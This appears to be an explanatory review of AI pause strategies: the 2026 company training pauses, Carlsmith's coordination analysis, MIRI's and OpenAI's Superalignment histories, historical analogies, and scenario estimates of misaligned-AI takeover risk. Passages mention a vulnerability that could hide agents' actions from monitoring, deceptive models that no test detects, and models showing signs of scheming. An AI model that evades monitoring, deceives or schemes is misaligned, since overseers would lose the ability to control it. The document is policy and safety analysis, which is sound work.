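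Defenders reply that they want early restrictions to hold while governments negotiate international rules, after which developers could build powerful systems that they had shown to be safe. Hardly anyone, they say, wants a brief halt in a few countries followed by unrestricted development. Governments did agree to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though many industries depended on them. They also limited the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a world government. Opponents answer that the great powers first built thousands of nuclear weapons, and that AI would be even more useful to armies and businesses.

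The objection about research is weaker now than it was in 2023. During a training pause, researchers can still work with existing models, which are far more capable than GPT-4 and show many of the failures they want to study. Amodei calls these models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A badly designed pause could still hinder this work. OpenAI's September halt covered evaluations and tool use, so it probably interrupted some safety research, whereas Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts such research. The reported gains from the 2026 pauses were mostly in security, and no pause lasted long enough to show whether alignment researchers would eventually run out of things to learn from existing models.

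The competitive harm from pausing is easier to see. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI publicly said its September halt had hurt it competitively. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up about half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months over China.

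However, we can't infer much from these figures about what a company would lose in a coordinated pause. If its main rivals stopped too, it wouldn't lose its lead over them, but everyone would have to be able to detect cheating. Nobody tested that in 2026. The pauses were also too short to test the worry about restarting with better chips after a long pause. At the opponents' rate of improvement, a dollar buys about 3% more computing power after six weeks and 32% more after a year. Companies also buy more chips, and if their total computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows by 17% in six weeks and quadruples in a year.

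### When restraint helps

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, gives a fuller account of when slowing down is worthwhile. He distinguishes restraint by one developer from restraint by several. A single developer can "burn a lead" by using its head start to work on safety before a rival overtakes it. It could also drop out of the race and do safety research for others to use. Most of the 2026 pauses resemble burning a lead. A developer can do this without anyone's permission, but only for as long as its lead lasts.

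Coordination may be easier than people assume. They often compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith gives an example with different incentives. Suppose a country believes there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. Assuming that it wins any race it enters, humanity's chance of survival is:

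| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The country races | 50% | 50% |
| The country holds back | 40% | 90% |

If the rival is racing, the country improves the odds of survival by racing too. But if the rival holds back, racing cuts the chance of survival from 90% to 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. A country might also care who leads the world afterwards. If it assigns a value of 1 to surviving as the leader, 0 to extinction and m to surviving through mutual restraint, it should hold back if its rival does whenever 0.9m is greater than 0.5, or m is above about 0.56.

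A government that expects its rival to cheat may cause the race it fears. A visible pause might make cooperation more believable, but a side that doesn't accept that AI could cause extinction has little reason to hold back. Carlsmith recognises this problem, and the events of 2026 suggest that it matters. Trump was sceptical about slowing down, and UA.News reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.

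Carlsmith also estimates how much a delay must reduce the risk from misalignment to be worthwhile. If other existential catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, have a combined probability of about 0.1% a year, and safe superintelligence would eliminate that risk, waiting another year improves humanity's chances if it cuts the risk from misalignment by more than 0.1 percentage points. This seems quite achievable at first, when researchers can still make the easiest improvements. They may learn more slowly later, so he objects to advocates who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before ending a pause.

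Carlsmith is less confident that an international pause could last for decades. Governments can watch large data centres and the few companies that make advanced chips, but better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance. He cites an estimate that this requirement halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in 8 × log₂(10), or about 27 months. With a hundredth, it would take 53 months. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the first project could need from 17 to 47 months. A pause might slow the discovery of better algorithms, but AI that automates research could speed it up. Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could probably rely on a pause for at least a few years.

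International restraint is also hard to combine with continued development. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's evidence that its next model is safe without passing the company's secrets to competitors. An international body would have to examine American models, and American officials would worry that the body's staff might pass the methods to China. If the countries avoided this by stopping all development, they would lose much of the alignment research the pause was supposed to make time for. If one country or a single joint project took control of AI, power could become dangerously concentrated. Democratic countries might also lose their lead to authoritarian ones.

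Carlsmith wants governments to build the ability to slow AI down, but he disagrees with campaigners who would largely abandon technical safety research in favour of a pause. A pause may last only a few years, and researchers need to be ready to use that time well, which is a good reason to fund both safety research and the ability to slow down.

### Pausing early or close to danger

Amodei now thinks the 2023 letter was premature. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei compared studying alignment in the models of that time to learning human psychology from bacteria. Those models couldn't act as coherent agents or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little about such dangers by pausing then. If he is right, his argument favours a later pause, although in Gan's model even a perfectly timed pause did only slightly better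 than an immediate one.

People who wait also need to recognise when to stop. Most of the 2026 pauses began after a model had done something alarming. Pausing after a failure works only if developers notice the failure and survive it, and the vulnerability that could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring shows how they might miss one. Anthropic's November delay is more encouraging because the company says no incident prompted it, but Anthropic set the standard and will decide when it has met it.

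The Institute for Progress, or IFP, an American think tank, proposes setting the conditions in advance. Its version of "pacing" has an "if-then" structure. Experts would first work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safer uses. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP wants policies to meet five criteria:

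- They target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible.
- They cost little, or bring other clear benefits, if the danger turns out to be small.
- They don't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- They don't create a regulator that people are likely to misuse.

This would be easier to defend politically than an immediate halt, since people who disagree about how fast AI will improve might still agree on what to do if it crosses a threshold. But IFP doesn't say where the thresholds should be, and developers may disagree about whether they have reached them. According to IFP, Anthropic's tests suggested that capabilities had begun to improve faster with its recent models, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of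 August 2026.

IFP would also let companies satisfy the rule by moving resources to customers and new applications instead of safety research. That does much less for survival in Gan's model, so a government that cared most about survival would need to require at least some safety research.

The most useful part of the proposal may be the preparation. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would help develop ways to check how others are using their computing power. It also wants industry and government to build a data centre where inspectors could test these methods, and American officials to prepare verification measures with China. Even a government that prefers a late pause would have to start this work early, because it may not have time to build the tools once a threshold is crossed.

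## Case histories: concentrated and parallel research programmes

More time helps only if researchers use it well. MIRI and OpenAI each committed to one ambitious alignment programme, and neither got the solution it wanted. People who favour parallel efforts usually point to successes outside AI, especially the Manhattan Project and the Covid vaccines.

### MIRI's search for new foundations

When Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000, they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an agent should reason and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. In 2017 it began a second programme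 that involved much more engineering.

The second programme looked for a new way to build AI that people could align. MIRI's leaders hoped to avoid relying on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments developers use to train today's neural networks. They wanted to find parts of thinking that people could understand directly. MIRI kept most of this work private.

At the end of 2020, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Part of the problem was speed, since research that would eventually succeed is useless if somebody builds AGI first. Soares didn't know whether his team had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

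If the programme failed because the team made mistakes, another team might succeed with the same idea, but if the theory was wrong, a second attempt would be a waste. Outsiders can't easily tell which was the cause, because so little of the work is public.

In 2017 it was also uncertain whether gradient descent would lead to AGI. MIRI's bet could pay off only if there was time to develop an alternative and AI developers adopted it. Those developers have since invested enormous sums in gradient descent, so it would now be hard to replace, even with a good alternative.

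The programme was MIRI's largest focus but never its only one. MIRI also supported new mathematical work on agency and on reasoning when none of one's hypotheses is true, and one of its researchers compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in total in 2020, including moving staff during the pandemic. This was a small sum for a field that wanted the variety Krakovna recommended. Several years of work by people with rare skills was probably a greater sacrifice than the money.

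One failure is weak evidence against concentration. Suppose someone thinks programmes like this are equally likely to have a 30% or a 2% success rate. After seeing one fail, they should lower their credence in the 30% rate from 50% to 42%. A sensible bet can also lose. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion calls a research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", although it produced essentially nothing. The same employee thinks the earlier agent foundations work clearly succeeded, because other researchers took up many of its ideas.

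MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2020 it had considered hosting a more diverse set of research projects, but in 2023 it made policy and communications its main priorities, ahead of research. It had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and in a poll that autumn its researchers' median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. Politicians and the public had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected.

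MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. One person there disagreed with the new priorities and thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. MIRI could change its priorities because it noticed its failure while there was still something else to try. An organisation that keeps believing in its one approach until somebody builds superintelligence will find out too late to try another.

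### Superalignment

OpenAI made a larger and more public bet in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI said it had no way to control a potentially superintelligent AI and that existing techniques would not be enough, but it was optimistic that "a focused, concerted effort" could solve the problem.

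The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to run it and align stronger systems step by step. To do this, the team would use AI to help people judge work they couldn't check alone, automate searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

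OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and continued its other safety work, so this wasn't pure all-or-nothing research either. But the announcement included little in the way of a fallback plan if the bet failed. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that it hoped its findings would in that case "let us and the community plan appropriately".

The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six unnamed people who said that the team never received anything close to this and that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn, but Leike had publicly supported part of this account when he resigned, saying that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024).

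The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year and the team received 5% of the 2023 amount each year, the team would get about 0.6% of the company's total in the fourth year.

Five US senators later wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would keep the promise (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). The company replied that it would, and that the 20% had always been for safety work across the company rather than for one team (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. However, OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than "safety". Without published figures, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept even the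 broader promise.

In Gan's model, raising a company's safety share from 5% to 20% would make it learn about safety one and a half times as fast. A promise that the company can reinterpret later may produce a much smaller gain.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Sutskever had voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to get the team computing power, though one of them said the team had been short of it from the start.

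Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. OpenAI had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. Despite the hopeful title of *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes writes that OpenAI's critics "have good reason to be skeptical". Safety researchers who work beside the people building models may find it easier to influence them but harder to protect a long project from the next product launch.

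Other safety staff left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in Fortune (2024) that nearly half of those working on long-term risks had left by August. OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which had studied how to prepare for the risks of AGI. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified about the closure in May 2026 as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said she heard at the end of 2024 that both AGI Readiness and Superalignment would close, but Kahn had reported the end of Superalignment in May 2024.

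These closures are common-cause failures at the organisational level. Several safety teams inside one company all depend on the same leaders for money, computing power and permission to continue, so they are less diversified than they can appear.

Superalignment lasted about ten months of its planned four years, so its end is very weak evidence about whether a properly funded team could have solved the problem. The team did publish experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation in December 2023. According to Leike, safety had lost out to "shiny products". OpenAI did not sacrifice the team to fund pauses or backup plans. Leike soon moved to Anthropic, which has since tested its own automated alignment researchers. The idea of automating alignment research survived because another organisation could take it up.

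### The Manhattan Project

When the United States set out to build an atomic bomb, success was less certain than it seems in hindsight. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which reactors would have to produce. In early 1942 nobody had made a useful amount of either.

In May 1942, scientists were considering three ways to separate uranium-235: passing uranium gas through porous barriers, bending beams of uranium with magnets, and spinning the gas in centrifuges. They also had two reactor designs for making plutonium. The officials in charge couldn't tell which of the five would work first and feared that Germany was ahead, so they recommended developing all of them. They dropped the centrifuge later that year and added another separation method, thermal diffusion, in 1944.

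The Manhattan Project's gas and magnetic plants for enriching uranium cost roughly half a billion dollars each, together about half of the project's total cost of nearly $2 billion. The plants had begun as alternatives, but no single one produced enough highly enriched uranium in time. In 1945 operators used them in sequence, with thermal diffusion enriching the uranium slightly, the gas plant enriching it further and the magnetic plant usually finishing the job. The success of the enrichment programme therefore doesn't show that one good method was enough, or that planners had been right to expect it would be.

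The two bomb designs are closer to a main plan and a backup. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of nuclear material into another. Its designers understood it well and at first expected to use it for both uranium and plutonium. An implosion bomb uses surrounding explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. A small group at the Los Alamos laboratory started work on this in 1943, although many colleagues doubted that anyone could make the explosion even enough.

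In spring 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè and his group tested the first plutonium from a reactor. It contained much more plutonium-240 than earlier samples, which came from a particle accelerator. Plutonium-240 releases neutrons spontaneously, and these would start the chain reaction before the gun had fully joined the two pieces of plutonium, so the bomb would blow itself apart with little power. In July, Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun and reorganised around implosion. It successfully tested an implosion bomb in New Mexico a year later.

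Implosion was a good backup because it was fast enough to avoid the problem that ruined the gun. It was also cheap to begin, since all of Los Alamos cost about 4% of the project's total and the early implosion group was a small part of the laboratory. Switching to it later took far more people and effort, but by then the laboratory knew it had to switch.

Without implosion, the project would still have had a uranium bomb, though it had only enough uranium for one by August 1945. The plutonium plants would have been nearly useless for weapons. So the backup saved a large investment, but the project was not certain to fail without it.

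The timing was also fortunate, because Segrè's measurement gave a clear answer about a year before anyone needed the bomb. The backup would have been much less valuable if he had found the problem a year later, or if nobody had started on implosion. In terms of the earlier formula for a backup's value, a good test exposed the main plan's failure, and the backup then worked. This suggests that q, the backup's chance of working after that failure, was high, but we can't infer from one success how high it was.

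### Covid vaccines

In early 2020 nobody knew whether any vaccine would protect people from Covid. Some of the most promising candidates used messenger RNA (mRNA), which gives the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus. No regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine before. Other candidates delivered such instructions in a harmless virus or contained the viral protein itself. Developers call these general methods platforms.

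The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, chose two vaccine candidates on each of three platforms. It paid companies to make doses before trials had finished, knowing that some might be wasted. This cost more than $10 billion. The government promised up to $2.1 billion to Sanofi and GSK, whose protein vaccine came too late for the American vaccination campaign. Regulators authorised two mRNA vaccines, Pfizer-BioNTech's and Moderna's, in December 2020. Pfizer had taken no government money for development but had a large advance order.

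Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, modelled how governments should choose a portfolio of vaccine candidates. In their model, a government keeps adding candidates, and factories to make them, as long as the expected benefit of getting vaccines sooner exceeds the extra cost. The right number of candidates depends on how much a country would gain from an earlier vaccine and on which candidates it already has.

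Their model doesn't treat candidates as independent. A problem might defeat every Covid vaccine, every vaccine on one platform, a narrower group within that platform, or only one candidate. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a Covid vaccine is possible at all, a 60% chance that any given platform then works, and a 40% chance that a candidate works if its platform does. A single candidate has a 21.6% chance of success. With six candidates, the chance that at least one works is:

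| How the six candidates are chosen | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All on one platform | 51% |
| Two on each of three platforms | 69% |
| One on each of six platforms | 73% |
| If failures were completely independent | 77% |

Even a hundred candidates on one platform couldn't raise the chance of a working vaccine above 54%, because the platform itself might fail. Adding a third candidate on each of the three platforms would raise the chance from 69% to 77%. If a vaccine were worth $500 billion and each candidate cost $1 billion, the three extra candidates would add about $38 billion of expected benefit for $3 billion. So a portfolio that looks wasteful after several vaccines have worked may have been too small when governments chose it.

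The actual vaccines had problems at more than one of these levels. CureVac's first mRNA vaccine prevented fewer than half of cases in its main trial, while the other two mRNA vaccines prevented more than 90% in theirs. The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines, which both used adenoviruses, caused rare but dangerous blood clots. All six American-backed candidates relied on the immune system recognising the virus's spike protein. If that hadn't worked, spreading money across platforms wouldn't have helped.

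By the same reasoning, a field that already funds RLHF and several similar training methods would usually gain more from adding a very different approach, such as Scientist AI, than from adding another variation, even if the different approach looked somewhat less promising on its own.

Diversifying was easier for vaccines than it is for alignment. Each vaccine company had its own scientists, and governments could spend more on other candidates without taking much from the leading one. Alignment projects often compete for the same few experienced researchers and the same computing power.

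### Selection and survivable failure

These four cases are not a fair test of whether parallel research works better than concentrated research. The Manhattan Project and the Covid vaccines are famous because they succeeded. No alignment programme of any kind has yet solved the problem, so a concentrated one could only appear here as a failure or as unfinished work. The budgets also differ enormously, with MIRI's for 2020 less than a thousandth of what Operation Warp Speed spent.

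Pursuing many approaches in parallel does not always succeed. Researchers have tested many HIV vaccines of different kinds since the 1980s, but regulators have licensed none, largely because the virus mutates quickly and hides in the body's own cells. The Apollo programme, by contrast, succeeded after comparing several ways to reach the Moon and committing to one in 1962.

Suppose again that someone thinks a kind of programme is equally likely to have a 30% or a 2% success rate. If they picked one such programme at random and it succeeded, their credence in the 30% rate should rise from 50% to 94%. But if they looked only at programmes that had succeeded, they would learn nothing about the rate from another success. These histories are much better evidence about how parallel projects can help than about how often they do.

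The Manhattan Project and vaccine developers could also survive failed attempts. The project lost time and money on a gun design that didn't work with plutonium, and vaccine developers had other candidates to try when a trial failed. Alignment research can survive failed attempts too, as MIRI's experience shows. But if somebody deploys a misaligned superintelligence, the number of other projects no longer matters.

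During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and later work supported him. The project had to rely on theory to assess this danger. A second bomb design couldn't have protected anyone from it, because each design would have been another chance to ignite the atmosphere.

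Parallel deployment of advanced AI could be dangerous in the same way. If five developers each deployed a superintelligence with an independent 10% chance of causing extinction, the total risk would be about 41%. The case for pursuing many alignment methods therefore does not justify letting many companies race to use them. One can consistently support many research teams while wanting very few, late deployments.

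Parallel research also needs a way to recognise success. Segrè could measure neutrons, and vaccine researchers could count infections, but alignment has no comparable test for deceptive models. Suppose ten independent approaches each have a 10% chance of producing an aligned superintelligence. There is a 65% chance that at least one works, but if people can't tell which and can deploy only one, their chance of survival is still 10%. A perfect test would raise it to 65%. With only one approach, the same test could show that it had failed, but people would have no alternative to deploy.

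## Expert judgement: whole strategies compared

We can't test which strategy gives humanity the best chance of survival, so a few specialists have estimated how dangerous each one would be if people followed it. Their numbers are rough guesses, but they show where the specialists disagree and how much each expects a slowdown to achieve.

### Planning for different amounts of political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five plans for reducing the risk that misaligned AI takes over. They differ in how much governments and companies are willing to do, and therefore in how much time people gain for safety work:

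| Plan | Who acts | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | Ten years, with slow and controlled progress in AI |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company that has little interest | Limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He still recommends focusing most effort on Plans C and D, where the outcome depends heavily on the leaders and staff of AI companies. Under both plans, people hurry to build AI that they can plausibly trust with the remaining safety work. Under Plan E, the priority is to create some political will.

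It can make sense to prefer Plan A but work on Plan D. A plan's risk shows how good it would be if people followed it, but the value of another month's work also depends on how likely they are to follow it and how much the work would improve it. Suppose, with invented likelihoods, that there is a 5% chance that people follow Plan A, which carries a 7% risk, and a 30% chance that they follow Plan D, which carries a 40% risk. Eliminating Plan A's risk would raise humanity's overall chance of survival by only 0.35 percentage points, while cutting Plan D's risk from 40% to 38% would raise it by 0.6 points.

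Someone can believe that a long coordinated pause is by far the best strategy and still spend their career on cheap safeguards for a company that will never pause. That choice isn't evidence that the company's strategy is good. The choice also depends on political conditions, which can change much faster than a research career can.

### A verified slowdown

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2040*, a far more detailed version of the safest plan. *AI 2040* presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the plan, the project chose this form because it thinks most AI policy proposals turn out to be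 unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed.

The plan starts with an inventory of chips, since governments can watch the large data centres and the few chip makers. In the story, the American president proposes a deal in 2029. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would do better with an enforced tie. Chip makers and the owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold, beginning with companies that own the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $100 million). Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites.

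Meanwhile, companies stop all new training but keep serving customers with existing models. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power for AI. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, gives a slightly different figure in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he says inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

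Training resumes in 2030, in monitored data centres and under a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. Companies must publish nearly everything about how they train their models, but customers' conversations stay private. The plan lets computing power grow but tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't take back a leaked algorithm.

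In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, the countries stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. Such systems could do a huge amount of research but should still be weak enough for people to supervise them and keep them in secure data centres, which wouldn't work with a superintelligence. AIs from different companies and countries also monitor each other. The first systems may be somewhat misaligned, so researchers start by trying to develop ones whose alignment research they can trust. They then use vast numbers of these trusted systems to work on aligning smarter AI.

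Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could finish this in a decade. But in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says it seems plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. If they can't, the plan allows the pause to continue. In the story they succeed, and a careful move towards superintelligence begins in 2040.

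This is a mixed strategy centred on alignment research, with a coordinated pause to give that research more time. It relies on AI passing through an intermediate stage, at about the level of the best humans, where development could stop. If a single training run could take AI from below human level to far above it, there would be no chance to stop at that stage.

Alexander gives several reasons for not stopping there indefinitely. Agreements break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could become dangerous, although the AI Futures Project estimates that this would take more than a decade. Like Carlsmith, he also worries that better hardware and algorithms could make secret projects easier, and that other catastrophes could happen while people wait.

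Plan A offers more than extra time. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, expects the dangerous period, from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over, to last about six years under the plan, instead of one in a race at nearly full speed. He also expects safety researchers to have 200,000 times as much computing power in total, and a million researcher-years of work instead of 200. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another of the plan's authors, argues that the amount of relevant safety effort and the size of the safety tax developers can bear matter more than the length of a slowdown.

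These ratios don't measure how much safer people would be. If each doubling of computing power produced the same gain in safety, as in Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, multiplying computing power by 200,000 would produce about 18 such gains. That would still be a lot, provided the research was on the right problem.

### The odds the plan's authors give

Lifland also compared Plan A with the main alternatives in a supplement to the scenario. Its letters overlap with Greenblatt's from 2025 but don't mean quite the same things. Plan D, for example, is now a race in which developers spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. Hamamoto reports these estimates:

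| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China slow down together and verify it | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The United States sabotages China's AI programme and spends the lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | American regulation slows companies down | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
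| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The chances of avoiding takeover and of a great future are Lifland's own medians, assuming that somebody attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range across five of the authors. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

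A world can avoid misaligned takeover without having a great future, for example if a few people use aligned AI to seize permanent power. Lifland estimates that Plan A is almost three times as good as Plan D at avoiding takeover and more than four times as good at producing a great future. The case for Plan A's slowdown is therefore stronger when the comparison includes the quality of the future, probably because the plan spreads advanced AI among dozens of companies in many countries. Critics of a long pause, by contrast, often expect it to concentrate power.

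The plan with the best odds is also one of the least likely to happen, which again raises the question of where to put additional effort. If campaigners shifted one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall chance of avoiding takeover would rise by 0.47 points. If researchers made Plan D five points safer, the overall chance would rise by 1.25 to 2.5 points, depending on how likely Plan D is. To match that, campaigners would have to shift 2.7 to 5.3 points from Plan D to Plan A. That may be possible, since political opinion can change quickly, but it would be a large increase for a plan with a 3–15% chance of happening.

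Rodriguez and Cox report that in July the authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. In October, Hamamoto found the lower range shown in the table. The authors may have become more pessimistic, or "something like it" may cover more agreements.

Their estimates of the remaining danger also differ. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A goes ahead, and calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone". But the authors' individual estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A range from 70% to 81%, which leaves a 19% to 30% risk. Kokotajlo may have been thinking of a well-run version of the plan, or not counting every takeover as a total catastrophe. Overall, he expects that people won't solve these problems in time.

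The six people who wrote the scenario together disagree most about short slowdowns, though they had presumably heard each other's arguments. If the leading company pauses briefly, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of takeover at about 70%, Lifland and Dean at 50%, Halstead at a third and Greenblatt at 20%. If Greenblatt is right, a better plan can reduce the risk by at most 20 percentage points, so there is much less reason to hold out for an international deal than if Kokotajlo is right.

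The project has already changed its advice about timing. In the story, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation, but in August the project wrote that it might be good to regulate American companies first and then extend the rules abroad. Kokotajlo argues that this would slow China too, because much Chinese progress builds on American progress. On 30 September he recommended to a US Senate subcommittee that companies cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from around half to something like 10%.

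Governments have good reason to start with domestic measures. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, before the president in the story proposes the deal. If Kokotajlo is right, governments would need something in place sooner than his own plan provides.

### Could governments carry it out?

The most basic technical objection is that counting chips doesn't control what researchers discover or share. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Publishing research would then spread the knowledge that people need to contain. The commenter would restrict who may work on advanced AI and make it a crime for them to share what they learn.

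One of the plan's authors was open to a stricter version but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Secrecy also creates a new problem, because if inspectors from both countries saw an extremely efficient algorithm, either government could run it without the other knowing. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, another defender answers a similar worry by saying that sudden design improvements that work with little computing power have been rare. This is a decent reason not to expect one in any particular year, but one is more likely to happen during a deal that lasts a decade.

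A second commenter doubts that regulators could keep up. In his example, an Indian company publishes too little about a training method that makes its model slightly smarter. American officials, who are also dealing with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish, investigate only after other companies have copied the method. A later report links the method to signs that models are scheming, but the evidence is unclear and world leaders are busy with other matters.

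The commenter thinks this sort of regulation would slow the development of algorithms by no more than a factor of two. The plan's supporters once hoped that publishing research would help, because nobody would gain an advantage from a secret discovery. But Romeo Dean, who led the plan's work on verification, has accepted that regulators will have to do most of the slowing, because publication also gives researchers a reason to make discoveries. If the commenter is right about regulators, Plan A would look more like a race with unusually good monitoring.

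Economists have a different complaint, which is that the story's growth figures are implausible. American output grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, and James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute called such growth close to "science fantasy". The growth rate matters for survival because the plan uses the new wealth to maintain support for the agreement. Every American adult would receive a dividend starting at $45,000 a year, and other countries would get a share of the benefits. If growth were much slower, people would have less reason to tolerate the restrictions and the loss of their jobs. The authors say they are uncertain about the figures but confident that AI will transform the economy.

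One reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* also suspects that much of the scenario is too strange to persuade politicians. That would hurt its 3–15% chance of adoption, although a plan can influence what officials consider without being adopted in full.

### Stopping altogether

The scenario includes a more drastic option, Plan S, in which governments halt frontier development indefinitely. The scenario's authors are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might be better than Plan A. But they prefer Plan A because they expect even a well-run halt to collapse, plausibly within a decade or so, and think the next race would then begin with less alignment research done.

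Lifland's figures give a rough estimate of how likely a halt must be to hold for it to be better than Plan A. Suppose a halt that holds until people know how to build superintelligence safely gives a 95% chance of avoiding takeover (an invented number), while a halt that collapses leads to a race like Plan D, with a 25% chance. The halt is then better than Plan A, which has a 72% chance, only if it is more than about 67% likely to hold. If a pessimist gives Plan A only a 40% chance and keeps the other figures the same, that threshold falls to about 21%.

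Supporters of a halt want to make its collapse less dangerous. One of them, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, proposed destroying many of the existing chips, chip factories and the machines used in them. If the agreement then failed, he estimates that countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, and they could use that time to revive the agreement. This plan depends less on strong regulators, because factories are much easier to find than algorithms.

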